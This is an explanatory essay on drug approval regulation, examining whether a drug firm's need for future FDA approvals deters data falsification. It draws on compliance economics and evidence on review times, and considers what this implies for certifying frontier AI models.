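# Drug approval, the incentive to comply with regulators, and what it means for certifying frontier AI

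## What approval regulation is and why it may reward good behaviour

Approval regulation requires a firm to test a product and get a regulator's permission, based on those tests, before selling or using it. Medicines are the best-known case. In the United States, a company may not market a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed the evidence and approved it. The European Medicines Agency and dozens of national regulators work in much the same way, as does the US Federal Aviation Administration when it certifies new aircraft designs. In recent years, researchers, legislators and the heads of some AI companies have proposed a similar regime for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

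Most drug companies seek approval for one product after another from the same regulator. This may give them a reason to comply that is separate from any fine, because a company caught cheating on one application has to bring its next one to the same agency. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell, his co-author at Harvard, describe this future-approval incentive for medicines in *An FDA for AI?* (2024).

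### One drug's path to market

Suppose a company has found a molecule that might treat heart failure. It first looks for signs that the molecule is poisonous, traditionally by giving it to animals. In September 2026 the FDA (2026) issued a rule replacing the term "animal tests" with "nonclinical tests", to make clear that companies may also use human cells, organs-on-chips or computer models where these suit the question. Animal studies are still legal, and the standard of evidence has not changed.

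The company then reaches its first gate, a point it may not lawfully pass without approval. Before giving the molecule to people, it must file an Investigational New Drug application as the drug's sponsor, the firm that submits a drug's applications and answers for their contents. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, a guide for patients, this first application contains the toxicity data, manufacturing information and the plan for each trial. Reviewers have 30 days to let the trials begin or to impose a clinical hold, for instance because volunteers would face unreasonable risk. Holds are rare. More often the agency sends comments on the trial design, and the sponsor is free to ignore them.

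That freedom can lead to a product being rejected. In 1982 Genentech, then a young biotechnology company, failed to ask whether the FDA would accept the outcomes its study measured, and the agency rejected the product, according to a former FDA employee's Asterisk review of Carpenter's history of the agency.

Human trials come in three phases. Phase 1 gives the drug to between 20 and 100 people for several months to find out how much the body tolerates and what the acute side effects are. By the FDA's figures, about 70% of drugs advance to the next phase. Phase 2 takes up to several hundred patients and lasts up to two years, and about a third of drugs advance. Phase 3, with 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years, should show whether the drug works and reveal rarer or slower side effects. Between 25 and 30% of drugs advance from it. At these rates, six or seven of every hundred drugs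 that enter Phase 1 get through Phase 3. By then a sponsor has spent money on the drug for years, so the temptation to adjust the data is presumably greatest when Phase 3 results are disappointing.

If the results are good, the sponsor files a New Drug Application, which must include reports on all its studies and the proposed labelling. The FDA then has 60 days to decide whether the file is complete enough to review, according to an agency account of the process. The FDA's *Priority Review* page describes two review tracks, in use since 1992, with a goal of ten months for standard applications and six for priority ones. Access to the faster track depends on the drug's medical promise, not on how the sponsor has behaved.

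Specialists in medicine, statistics, pharmacology and other fields each review their part of the file. The FDA's *Step 4* explains that inspectors also travel to the trial sites to look for evidence that someone has fabricated, manipulated or withheld data. A senior official makes the decision. The agency can also ask for further analysis or new studies, at which point some sponsors give up.

The agency has changed how much evidence it wants. In its guide for patients, it still tells developers to submit adequate data from two large controlled trials. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) reviewed every novel drug approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that since 2017, approvals have most often rested on one study. By December 2026, a guest column in the trade publication Clinical Supply Leader, *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*, treated the agency's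 "one-trial approval standard" as established. When an approval rests on one trial, no second trial can contradict a false result.

The sponsor's duties continue after the drug goes on sale. The FDA may require more trials, known as Phase 4. It collects reports of adverse events, inspects factories and regulates advertising, and it can change the label or take the drug off the market. The sponsor therefore stays in contact with the agency for as long as it sells the drug, and usually has its next drugs in trials under the agency's supervision during that time.

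### What separates approval from other rules

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a regime in which the regulator can both require tests and refuse permission based on the results.

Under a registration rule, a firm tells the state that it exists or that it has a certain product, and can then carry on. Under a disclosure rule, it must hand over information, perhaps including test results, but no official has to be satisfied with them. A 2023 US executive order, for example, required developers of certain large AI models to report the results of safety tests, but they did not need permission to proceed. A fine comes after the breach, and a firm can weigh the expected fine against the expected gain. Many licensing rules hold a firm back only until it has paid a fee or completed a form. Carpenter (2024) points out in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that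 the FDA itself does not use approval everywhere, since it mostly inspects food and does not clear it before sale.

The FDA registers trials and imposes fines as well as approving drugs, so when a drug company obeys the rules, the need for approval is rarely the only possible explanation.

The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let federal officials inspect medicines and remove them after they went on sale. Only vaccines and similar products needed something like prior approval, under a law of 1902. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company sold a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity, as Cole Salvador recounts in *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving AI models. The medicine contained diethylene glycol, a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring evidence of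 safety before sale, and gave the FDA 60 days to object. The next change followed thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects in Western Europe and that Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had declined to approve. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 required proof that a drug works, extended the agency's authority over clinical research and lengthened the time for objection to 180 days. According to the reviewer in Asterisk, Carpenter's history attributes less to the disasters than most accounts do, because the FDA and its allies in Congress had already wanted these powers, and a Senate subcommittee leaked the Kelsey story to the *Washington Post* while the bill was foundering.

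### Carpenter and Ezell's argument

Carpenter and Ezell identify two incentives in this arrangement. The first applies to each product separately. A regulator probably sets a higher bar for selling a drug than the company would set for itself, so the company runs more tests and follows the regulator's preferred methods more closely. Those tests account for most of the cost of regulation, and the decision that follows adds little.

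The second incentive is that a company's conduct over one product can affect the approval of its next. A drug company usually has some products on sale and others in its development pipeline. The newest products earn more than the older ones, partly because patents expire and other makers may then sell copies at a lower price. A company that is profitable today therefore cannot expect to remain so on the drugs it already sells. Its profits depend "heavily upon a stream of new molecules to be authorized in the future", and the same agency will decide whether to authorise them. A good reputation with the agency can raise the chance of approval and shorten the expected wait, so that sales start earlier. Even a profitable firm therefore has strong reason to behave "well" in front of the regulator.

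Carpenter made an earlier version of the argument in a draft he wrote alone, dated January 2024. He calls the property "long-range interaction" and notes that most formal models of approval regulation leave it out, with two exceptions, both from his own work. The passage in the draft covers only the company's dependence on future approvals. The later paper added the sentence about how good standing affects the chance and speed of approval. This addition matters because a company that needs ten more approvals has no special reason to be honest about the first unless the agency will treat the other nine differently as a result.

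Carpenter and Ezell deduce all this from how drug companies earn their money, and they do not estimate how strong the effect is. They also put "well" in quotation marks without defining it. It could mean running the extra study a reviewer suggests, answering letters promptly, or not inventing patients. A company might be scrupulous about the first two, which the agency sees every week, and still invent patients.

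According to the review in Asterisk, drug companies began to place "regulatory affairs" departments at the centre of their organisations in the decades after 1962. This is some indirect evidence that they cared about a long relationship with one agency. It is weaker evidence about whether they cheated, because such a department might keep the regulator content either by preventing misconduct or by hiding it.

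If new drugs earn the most, companies also have a strong incentive to get the current one approved with false data. A small company whose only asset is one promising molecule may have more to gain from cheating once than it could ever lose later. The people who alter a dataset are also not always the ones who will be responsible for the company's pipeline ten years later.

Finally, a company's good standing has to last until its next application. Some of it is recorded in files and inspection reports, but some surely depends on what reviewers remember. The former employee writing in Asterisk reported that the FDA had lost an estimated 15% of its staff to cuts, along with many of its most experienced leaders, and that its political leadership was overruling the decisions of those who remained. Years of good conduct are worth less to a company if the reviewer who saw it has left, or if someone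 above the reviewer may decide on other grounds.

### The conditions behind drug approval

Carpenter and Ezell argue that approval works for medicines because medicines meet several conditions that other products may not. The product is identifiable because a molecule has a fixed structure and a defined legal status, so the results from thousands of patients all concern the same thing and statisticians can pool them. The firms are also identifiable, since developing a drug costs a great deal, a patent needs a named claimant and every application has a sponsor.

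The risks of a drug are measurable. For example, drugs often damage the liver, and doctors know what that damage looks like, how to count cases of it and what tends to follow. Researchers can estimate its probability in a large trial. Although a drug could in principle cause endless kinds of harm, regulators know where to look for most of them.

Testing is observable because the FDA must clear a drug before human trials begin, and because hospitals, funding bodies and outside statisticians take part in the trials. Development is observable too, because a company would struggle to sell a secret medicine when insurers pay only for listed products from recognised providers. This is less true at the edges of the market, such as supplements and home-grown cannabis. Carpenter and Ezell add a sixth condition that supports the others: the industry must have a manageable number of firms and be surrounded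 by professions, especially physicians, that enforce their own standards. They suspect that approval regulation works best where a few large firms dominate, but say nobody has proved it.

They present these as conditions for approval regulation in general, but the future-approval incentive needs most of them too. An agency can hold an offence against a firm only if it learns of the offence and knows which firm committed it. The list leaves a gap here, because an agency can fairly easily observe that a trial took place but will find it much harder to observe whether the trial's numbers are true. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge in a footnote that a sponsor sometimes has access to Phase 3 records that the regulator lacks. A sponsor inclined to cheat would do so in those records, and the agency would then have to rely on its site inspections or on someone inside the company to report it.

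In *Certified Safe*, Salvador applies the argument to frontier AI, reasoning that a developer whose later approvals became slower or stricter would soon fall far behind its rivals. But he also warns that firms may have strong reasons to evade the rules as immensely valuable AI comes within reach, which lends some support to the opposite view, that competition will break the incentive to comply.

Medicines, cars and aircraft have a longer record than frontier AI, so they offer a better test of whether needing the next approval makes firms comply. If Carpenter and Ezell are right, firms with many products in development should seldom falsify their evidence, and firms that rarely need a new approval should be more willing to risk it.

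## When the next approval outweighs the gain from cheating

The need for future approval will make a firm comply only if the firm stands to lose more than it could gain by cheating. Economists usually begin with a firm that deals with its regulator once. In his classic 1968 analysis, *Crime and Punishment* (reprinted as Becker, 1974), Gary Becker explained that people commit an offence if they expect more benefit from it than from any other use of their time and resources. Offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different benefits and costs.

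For a firm that cares only about profit, this gives a simple condition. The firm complies if

G < p × F

where G is its gain from cheating, p is the chance that the regulator detects the offence and F is the fine. If a company could gain $10 million by falsifying a result and had a one-in-ten chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $100 million. Doubling p has the same effect as doubling F in this formula. Becker noted, however, that people with judicial experience commonly think the likelihood of punishment matters more than its severity.

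Regulators often cannot set F high enough. *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes, 2000), a survey of the economics of enforcement, gives several reasons. Many statutes set a maximum fine, and severe penalties can seem arbitrary when agencies rarely use them. A firm also cannot pay more than it owns, so some large corporations put their riskiest activities into subsidiaries with few assets.

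### Adding the later approvals

A company with more products to submit has something else to lose. It complies if

G < p × (F + N × c)

where N is the number of later approvals that the offence would affect and c is the loss on each. The law may limit the fine, but N × c grows with the company's own prospects.

Suppose the regulator reacts to an offence by taking longer over the company's later drugs. If a drug's sales are flat and its selling period has a fixed end, such as the expiry of a patent, the company never recovers the sales it misses during the delay. The loss is then

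c = lifetime profit × delay ÷ selling life

A delay loses the company sales because the selling period ends on a fixed date. If the period kept its full length and began whenever approval came, the company would earn the same profit later and lose only the interest. The formula understates the loss because it assumes flat sales. Sales of a new drug usually take time to build up, so a company that launches late loses some of its best months at the end of the period.

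N should count the approvals a company can expect, which are far fewer than the molecules in its laboratories. At the FDA's success rates for the three phases, a company would need to start trials of about sixty drugs to expect four to pass all three.

### An invented drug company

A hypothetical company expects each of its future drugs to earn $3 billion over a selling life of 12 years, so a six-month delay costs it $125 million per drug. If a detected offence would delay four later drugs, the company stands to lose $500 million plus the fine. With a 50% chance of detection, its expected loss is $250 million plus half the fine. The results below change one term at a time.

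| Change to the example | Loss on each later drug | Expected loss, leaving out the fine |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $125 million | $250 million |
| One later drug | $125 million | $62.5 million |
| Ten later drugs | $125 million | $625 million |
| 10% chance of detection | $125 million | $50 million |
| Delay of two months | $42 million | $83 million |
| Delay of two years | $500 million | $1 billion |
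| Selling life of six years, same lifetime profit | $250 million | $500 million |

A shorter selling life makes each month of delay more expensive, which is why Salvador expects delay to hurt AI developers so badly.

These figures don't discount future losses, but companies give less weight to a dollar lost in eight years than to a dollar lost today. If the company discounts future profits at 10% a year, and its four later drugs come up for approval two, four, six and eight years after the offence, the expected loss falls from $250 million to about $159 million.

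The detection lag, the time between a violation and its discovery, reduces the loss further. If the regulator takes five years to discover the violation, it will already have approved two of the four drugs, and the expected loss on the other two is only about $64 million. A company that keeps submitting a drug every two years would still have its next four drugs at risk, but later, and would expect to lose about $108 million. A long lag also increases the gain, because the company sells the drug until the violation is discovered.

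Whether a loss of $250 million is enough depends on what the company hopes to gain. Suppose its current drug works, and false data would only bring approval forward by six months. The gain is then $125 million, so the company should comply even without a fine.

Now suppose the drug has failed its trial and would earn $3 billion if false data got it approved. If the regulator discovers the fraud after five years and withdraws the drug, the company earns $1.25 billion. If the regulator never discovers it, the company earns the full $3 billion. If these outcomes are equally likely, the expected gain without discounting is about $2.1 billion, more than eight times the expected loss on later approvals. To make up the difference without a fine, the regulator would have to delay each of the four later drugs by more than four years. On these numbers, the future-approval incentive can stop a company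 from cutting corners on a drug that works, but it is far too weak to stop a company from hiding that a drug failed.

### Closer scrutiny in place of higher fines

The economist Winston Harrington developed a related argument in 1988 to explain why American factories seemed to obey pollution rules most of the time even though they had so little to fear from fines. Heyes cites Connecticut as typical of Harrington's evidence. In an average year, regulators there penalized 21 of 800 known violations. The average penalty was $221, or less than $6 when spread across all 800 violations.

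Compliance may have been lower than it looked, since agencies count a factory as compliant unless they can show otherwise. But an early White House study cited by Heyes found that 65% of industrial sources broke air pollution limits at some point, though they did so only 11% of the time.

In Harrington's model, the agency divides firms into two groups according to their last inspection. If an inspector finds a violation at a firm in the lenient group, the agency imposes no fine but moves the firm to the strict group. There, a violation brings the maximum fine, and a clean inspection returns the firm to the lenient group.

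Suppose compliance costs a firm $15,000 a year, the maximum fine is $10,000 and inspectors come every year. If the agency fined every violation, the firm would pay the fine each year and never comply. With two groups, the firm violates in the first year without being fined and moves to the strict group. In the second year it can comply for $15,000 and return to the lenient group, so it spends $15,000 every two years. If it stayed in the strict group and kept violating, it would pay $20,000 in fines every two years. Unless it discounts the future very heavily, it will therefore comply every second year, and the agency will never collect a fine.

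A drug company's next application gives its regulator similar leverage. But the firm in Harrington's simplest model breaks the rules while it is in good standing, because losing that standing costs less than complying, and it complies only while it is in the strict group. Carpenter and Ezell expect firms to behave well to keep their good standing, which would require closer scrutiny to cost them much more than it costs Harrington's firm. A six-month delay to a profitable drug might well cost that much.

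The model also depends on some strong assumptions. *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Raymond, 1999) shows that the result may not hold when firms differ and the agency does not know what compliance costs them. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) reports a laboratory experiment based on the model, in which participants moved between two inspection groups. Their compliance changed less sharply than the theory predicts, which limited rationality could explain.

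Better evidence comes from the Clean Air Act, under which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) classes some repeat offenders as high-priority violators. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer's *Escalation of Scrutiny* (2018) describes a Texas oil refinery that received this status in 2011 after a wrongly closed valve caused a leak. When the refinery had another minor release in 2012, of a kind that had happened there before, regulators doubled the fine. The status ended in 2013, after the refinery made two investments in pollution control.

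Using more than 2.3 million quarterly records from industrial plants, Blundell and his co-authors estimated that high-priority status alone is as bad for a plant as a fine of $10,900 per quarter. In the final version of the study, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) estimated that without escalating enforcement, pollution damages would rise by 164% if total fines stayed the same. Keeping damages at their current level would require 519% more in fines. These figures come from simulating how plants would respond, since the EPA has not tried enforcement without escalation. Even so, the results suggest that a firm's record can be a powerful enforcement tool, at least where the regulator also inspects often and raises its fines.

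Repeated dealings can also lead a regulator to overlook offences. In *Regulatory Dealing*, Heyes and Rickman (1999) offer another explanation for Harrington's puzzle, in which an agency tolerates violations in one area in return for compliance in another. With the costs in the example above, a firm with two plants would rather spend $15,000 to make one comply than pay $20,000 in fines for both. The agency gets one compliant plant where strict enforcement would have got it none. If a drug regulator made such bargains, a company's good relations with it would be weak evidence that the company had reported all its data honestly.

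### What the models of drug approval contain

The agency in Harrington's model checks whether firms obey a known rule, whereas a drug regulator must decide whether a product is good enough when the evidence is incomplete. Several economic models describe that decision.

Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, modelled a regulator that can approve a drug now or wait for more evidence. The regulator estimates the drug's danger from the number of people harmed in trials, although chance makes the early results unreliable. Approving a dangerous drug would damage the regulator's reputation, and a recall would not repair it, so Carpenter treats approval as irreversible. Patients press for new treatments, which gives the regulator a reason not to wait. It approves the drug once the estimated danger falls below a threshold, which starts strict and loosens as evidence accumulates because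 there is less left to learn by waiting.

In the model, a drug's danger has two parts, one specific to the drug and one shared by everything the company makes. The regulator learns more about the shared part with each application. Its uncertainty about an unknown company, measured as a variance, is 1. This falls to 1/2 after one approved drug and to 1/5 after four. A less uncertain regulator has less reason to wait, so if two companies are equally safe, the one with more past applications can expect faster approval. Statistical studies of FDA review times had already found this advantage. In the model, a familiar company may be approved sooner than an unknown one even if its safety record is somewhat worse than average.

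This rewards a company for being well known rather than for behaving well. The regulator also judges a company by the average of its submissions, so one bad drug among twenty changes its estimate of the company much less than one among two. A long record could therefore protect a company from the consequences of a single offence, and so weaken the incentive from future approvals in the companies where it should be strongest.

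The companies in Carpenter's model also never decide whether to cheat. Their drugs arrive at a constant rate whatever the regulator does, and the trial data are genuine. The paper does include a "pipeline value", a term Carpenter used again in his 2024 draft on AI, but it refers to future drugs for the same disease from any company. The prospect of good future drugs makes the regulator less eager to approve the present one.

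In *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, Carpenter and Ting (2007) model a company that chooses at each stage whether to experiment, submit its product or withdraw it. The company can run up to two experiments, each of which succeeds or fails in public. It knows more about the product than the regulator does, and the regulator wants higher quality than the company does. The regulator rejects a product with no successes and approves one with two. After a single success, it may be unable to tell a good product from one that is slightly too weak, so it sometimes rejects at random to discourage companies with weaker products from submitting. As a result, it approves some bad products and rejects some good ones.

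The company in this model "has only one product", so it has no later approval to protect. The same is true in *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2009), which uses a similar game to study how required testing affects consumers' confidence.

*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) likewise studies a single product and one irreversible decision. The company pays for research and wants approval whether or not the product is good. When results are too discouraging, it gives up sooner than the regulator would like, because the regulator benefits from the research without paying for it. A regulator that can commit to a standard in advance therefore sets a lower one than a regulator that cannot, since the company will test for longer if approval is easier to get. Both sides are better off. An earlier draft (Henry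 and Ottaviani, 2014) also considered a company that strategically withholds information. In the published model everyone sees the results, so the company cannot falsify them.

None of these models includes a company that considers its next application when deciding whether to falsify data. The inequality with N and c does, but it assumes how the regulator will react. The models are more useful for judging whether a regulator would react that way.

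### Where the incentive fails

A company with one product and no plans for another has an N of zero. Only the fine can deter it, and the fine can't be large if the company has few assets beyond the product. Its owners may also hope to sell the company as soon as the drug is approved. A large group might create such a company on purpose by giving a doubtful drug to a subsidiary. The regulator would then have to hold the subsidiary's offence against the parent.

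Companies with many products have a similar problem when they reach their last one. A company that knows it is making its final application has no later approval to lose. This can also remove the incentive to comply on earlier applications. A regulator that expects cheating on the final application will examine it closely whatever the company did before. Cheating on the second-to-last application then brings no extra scrutiny, so the company has no reason to avoid it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier application.

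The chain breaks if nobody knows which application will be the last. If there is always an 80% chance of another application, the company can expect four more. If the chance drops to 50%, perhaps because the company is close to bankruptcy, it can expect only one, and the expected loss in the invented example falls to $62.5 million. *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, which applies the theory of repeated games to regulation, treats concern about future encounters as a condition of cooperation between firms and enforcers. Selling the company need not end that concern, because a careful buyer will pay less for a company that might be hiding an offence.

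Weak detection reduces every loss in the formula, including the fine. *Certainty of Punishment*, a study of pollution enforcement, found evidence that where enforcement is weak, making punishment more likely or more severe can be counterproductive. Where enforcement was strong, both changes deterred pollution, and making punishment more likely had the larger effect.

Firms can also lower the chance of detection. Heyes describes a model in which factories spend money to hide violations, for example by adding clean but useless equipment for inspectors to sample. Heavier penalties give factories more reason to do this and can increase pollution. The prospect of losing later approvals could affect a drug company in the same way. A company with ten drugs in development has more reason to comply than a company with one, but it also has more reason to keep quiet if an employee has already falsified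 data. To get companies to report falsified data, a regulator has to treat those that confess much better than those it catches.

The inequality also treats the company as one person. A research director who expects to leave in three years has little to fear from a discovery in the fifth year, even if it costs the company $500 million. As Heyes points out, penalties on shareholders work only if the shareholders can control what employees do. Some regulators therefore seek penalties against individuals, including prison. Companies could create a similar incentive by holding back part of a manager's pay until the detection lag has passed.

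This assumes that the regulator will carry out its threat. According to Shimshack and Ward (2019), harsh treatment of frequent violators is standard practice at the FDA and many other American agencies. But they argue that keeping a threat credible against such firms takes more of the regulator's resources, because it has to keep penalizing them. Those penalties can also greatly improve compliance at other firms. In a study of water pollution, Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that one additional fine reduced violations across a state by about two-thirds in the following year, including its effect through the regulator's reputation. Sanctions other than fines had no detectable effect, although few of those can have cost a firm as much as a delayed drug would.

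If a company that once falsified data returns with a good drug, delaying the drug purely as punishment would hurt patients, so the company has reason to doubt that the regulator would do it. Carpenter's model suggests a more credible threat. A regulator that doubts the company's data will want to check them more carefully even if it has no wish to punish, and the checking delays approval. But patients with no other treatment will press for a quick decision, and in the model approval comes sooner when that pressure is stronger. The regulator would therefore find it hardest to delay a drug for a disease that has no existing treatment.

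## How a firm's record affects the FDA's review of its next drug

The future-approval incentive works only if a regulator treats a company differently because of its past. At the FDA, the length of a review depends partly on who submits the drug. Researchers have mostly explained this by how often the company has applied, how large it is or how much scientific prestige it has, and have not measured whether it was honest.

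### Familiar companies wait less

The working paper *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004) examined 766 new drugs that companies submitted to the FDA between 1979 and 2000. Most earlier studies covered only approved drugs, but this one also included those that the FDA had rejected or was still reviewing and those that companies had withdrawn. After 15 months of review, the FDA had approved more than 40% of the drugs from the largest companies but only 15% of those from small ones.

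To explain the gap, the authors estimated how a drug's expected review time varied with the company's sales, past applications and lobbying, and with the disease the drug treated. The estimates below come from several versions of their model.

| Difference between companies or drugs | Estimated change in review time |
|---|---|
| Six more past submissions | 3 months shorter |
| Thirty past submissions instead of one | 15 to 18 months shorter |
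| Company formed by a merger | 7 months shorter |
| Sales of $5.8 billion instead of $2.1 billion, ignoring past submissions | 2 months shorter |
| Foreign company instead of American | 2 months shorter |
| Company 51 years older | 3 months longer |
| Tenth drug for a disease instead of the first | 2 months longer |

Approved drugs in the sample spent an average of about 25 months under review, so a three-month gain is useful. It would be worth about $62 million per drug to the invented company in the previous section.

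Carpenter and his co-authors attribute 30 to 55% of large companies' advantage to the FDA's familiarity with them, and as much as 70% to the combined effects of familiarity and disease politics, which includes favour for the first drugs to treat a disease. Political influence explains little of the advantage. Lobbying had no consistent effect once the authors accounted for past submissions, and foreign companies, which cannot contribute directly to American election campaigns, did better than domestic ones.

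The merger estimate is harder to interpret because the count of submissions restarted whenever two companies merged. A large merged company could therefore look inexperienced in the data even though the FDA knew both of the original companies. Some of the seven months probably reflects those companies' history.

Experienced companies might also get faster reviews because they write better applications. Carpenter's later history of the agency, *Reputation and Power* (2010), gives reasons to think that companies learned a great deal about the FDA. Asterisk's review of the book says the agency can order companies to act, keep their drugs off the market and define the concepts they have to use, such as what counts as proof that a drug works. *Drug Kingpin*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that few federal agencies can keep a product off the market like this.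 Companies complained of the FDA's "dilatory tactics", but they also made pharmacology central to drug development because the agency demanded it. FDA staff now routinely meet companies to explain what evidence they expect. A company that has been through many of these meetings should know better than a newcomer what a reviewer will ask.

Carpenter and colleagues still think that the agency's learning matters more. Older companies did not get faster reviews, as they might have if long experience of the FDA were the cause. Each past submission also seemed to help merged companies more than others, even though large companies that merge have little left to learn about the agency. Neither point is conclusive, since a company's age is a poor guide to how many applications its current staff have prepared. Carpenter and colleagues suggest a better test, which they did not run, of whether the advantage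 changes with conditions inside the FDA, such as staff turnover. If the advantage shrinks when reviewers leave, it probably came from those reviewers' knowledge of the company.

Even if the study's interpretation is correct, the advantage comes from being well known, as in Carpenter's formal model. A falsified application would add to a company's count of submissions just as an honest one would. The study therefore suggests that the FDA responds to a company's history, but doesn't show that it responds to cheating.

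Experienced companies may have an advantage before the review begins. Companies with more past submissions were more likely to receive a priority rating, while companies with larger sales were not. The rating is supposed to reflect a drug's medical promise, so either experienced companies submit more promising drugs or their standing affects how officials judge that promise.

### Prestige, crowded markets and user fees

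Olson (1997), in *Firm Characteristics and the Speed of FDA Approval*, examined reviews from 1990 to 1992. Companies that were less diversified and more research-intensive got shorter reviews, even after she controlled for differences between their drugs. Her explanation is that reviewers who are unsure whether a drug is dangerous or ineffective treat facts about the company as clues.

Some of those clues have little to do with the drug. *Arbiter of science* (2012) studied 839 drugs approved between 1990 and 2004 and found that the FDA reviewed drugs faster when they came from companies with higher scientific status. An earlier version, quoted in Overcoming Bias' *FDA Serves Status*, measured status by how often other companies' patents cited the company's patents. Drugs from companies in the top 15% spent about 200 days less under review than those from a company of median status. Status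 in unrelated fields of medicine had a stronger effect than status in the drug's own field, which suggests that reviewers weren't using status only to judge the drug.

The effect of status also grew after a major drug withdrawal elsewhere in the industry. High status seems to help a company most when the regulator is nervous. This could strengthen the future-approval incentive if companies earned their status by behaving well. But a company with excellent laboratories and widely cited patents can still conceal a bad trial.

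Other differences in review speed have nothing to do with the company. In *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (2010), Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and five co-authors tested the advantage of early drugs on a larger sample of 1,080 drugs submitted from 1950 to 2006 and later approved. Drugs later in the queue for a disease waited 3.6 months longer for each standard-deviation increase in the logarithm of their place. The pattern depended heavily on features of the disease, not of the company. The researchers attribute the longer waits to patients pressing less hard for a new drug once they have one that works.

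The FDA's existing knowledge can also slow a review. UT Austin's *Old Drug Standards Delay New Drug Approvals* (2020) describes a study by Francisco Polidoro of 291 drugs approved over 35 years. More than half of the new drugs took over 20 months to win approval when the agency had more information about existing drugs for the same condition, compared with only 20% when it had less. A company that has worked on one disease for decades might therefore benefit from being familiar to reviewers but also face delays because they know the disease well.

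Most of this evidence is old, and the system changed in 1992, when companies began paying the FDA user fees and the agency began working to target dates for its reviews. In *Regulatory Reform and Bureaucratic Responsiveness to Firms*, Olson (2000) compared drugs approved before and after the change, up to 1995, and found that reviewers had become less responsive to differences among companies. Carpenter and his co-authors found that the effect of past submissions fell by half after 1992.

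Both of Olson's studies may understate the differences, because they leave out drugs that never won approval. When Carpenter and his co-authors left out those drugs, their estimate of the advantage from size fell by more than half. Still, a familiar company has much less to gain from a faster review when the target is ten months than it did when reviews took two years. A company's standing probably matters more now to whether the FDA approves a drug on the first attempt, since a rejected company has to fix the problems and wait through another review.

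### What happens after an offence

The FDA can formally freeze a company's applications when it finds false data. But no published study appears to measure how the agency's ordinary reviews of a company's later drugs change after it catches that company in misconduct.

The closest research is on medical devices. In *Recalls, Innovation, and Competitor Response*, Ball, Macher and Stern (2019) linked companies' recalls from 2003 to 2015 with their later submissions to the FDA. They estimated that a recall delayed a company's next modest innovation in the same type of product by more than six months. In 2005, for example, Guidant recalled several of its implantable defibrillators after patients died. It did not submit a new one for six years, while its main rivals submitted theirs in quick succession.

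This delay comes before the company submits its next device, so it is not evidence that the FDA reviewed that device more slowly. The authors think engineers who were busy with the recall had less time for new products. The delay occurred mainly in the type of product recalled, which fits their explanation better than a general loss of trust in the company. Recalls are also a poor measure of misconduct, because an honest company can make a faulty device and companies started all the recalls in the study voluntarily.

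A bad record has a more direct effect when it concerns a factory. If FDA inspectors find violations and the company does not correct them, the agency may send a warning letter. *FDA Enforcement Trends*, a review by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says the FDA will then typically not approve new drug applications until it is satisfied that the factory has fixed everything. According to Duke-Margolis' *Meeting Summary Continual Improvement of CDER BLAs* (2025), serious findings at factories were the largest contributor to the FDA's rejections of biological drugs between 2018 and 2023.

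A company that makes ten drugs in one factory therefore has a strong reason to keep it in order. As in Harrington's model, the company can escape the stricter treatment by correcting the problem. But the delay depends on the factory's current condition, not the company's honesty. An inspector checking for contamination will not discover that someone altered a clinical trial. A company that uses a contractor's factory can also lose months because of the contractor's failings, even if it did nothing wrong itself.

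Officials seem to remember companies that break their promises. The Gray Sheet's *The Road To Restoring Credibility* quotes Steven Silverman, a former head of compliance for medical devices at the FDA, who in 2011 called it "tiresome" when companies paid "lip service" to fixing their problems. It also describes how staff at Gambro Renal Products worked to change the agency's opinion of their company after a 2006 import ban.

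However, the officials who remember a firm's record may not be the ones who review its next product. Senior FDA staff told Ball and colleagues that coordination between the people who approve devices and those who monitor compliance was limited or non-existent. Carpenter likewise said in Pharmaceutical Executive's *Science and Politics at the FDA* (2010) that the industry wrongly sees the FDA as a monolith. Findings about factories evidently reach the people who decide on drugs, but a compliance officer's low opinion of a company might not.

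Deterrence depends on what companies believe, though, and they may think the FDA remembers past offences for longer than it does. Law firms and the trade press warn them that a bad record will hurt their later applications. A company that believes these warnings has a reason to comply even if its next reviewer would never hear about the offence.

### How many companies come back

The incentive also depends on companies having later drugs to submit. Gaffney (2014), in *How Many Drug Companies Manage to Get Two New Drugs Approved by FDA?*, reports a count by Michael Kinch of Washington University. Of the 223 companies that had ever won approval for a new drug, only 106 had won a second. From the 1930s to the 1970s, 70 to 95% of companies with one approval went on to get another, but only 10% did between 2001 and 2010.

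The last figure probably exaggerates the decline. A second approval usually took six to eight years, so companies that won their first late in the decade had little time to win another before Kinch published his count. The main cause of the decline was mergers and acquisitions. Other firms had bought 58% of the companies with at least one approval, and only a third were still independent.

Many companies submit only one drug to the FDA, while a smaller group submits repeatedly and accounts for a large share of the drugs. In the sample that Carpenter and his co-authors used, the average drug came from a company with between six and seven submissions. The future-approval incentive could therefore apply to much of the drug supply but not to a large number of companies.

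A small company may feel the incentive indirectly if it hopes to sell itself or license its drug. The buyer often has other drugs to submit, and its own standing with the FDA may suffer if the data turn out to be false. The seller's incentive also depends on how the buyer pays. Licensing deals often combine an upfront payment with further payments when the drug reaches certain milestones. If one milestone is a successful trial, the seller profits from a good result whether or not it is true. A royalty on sales gives the seller more reason to care about what the FDA discovers later.

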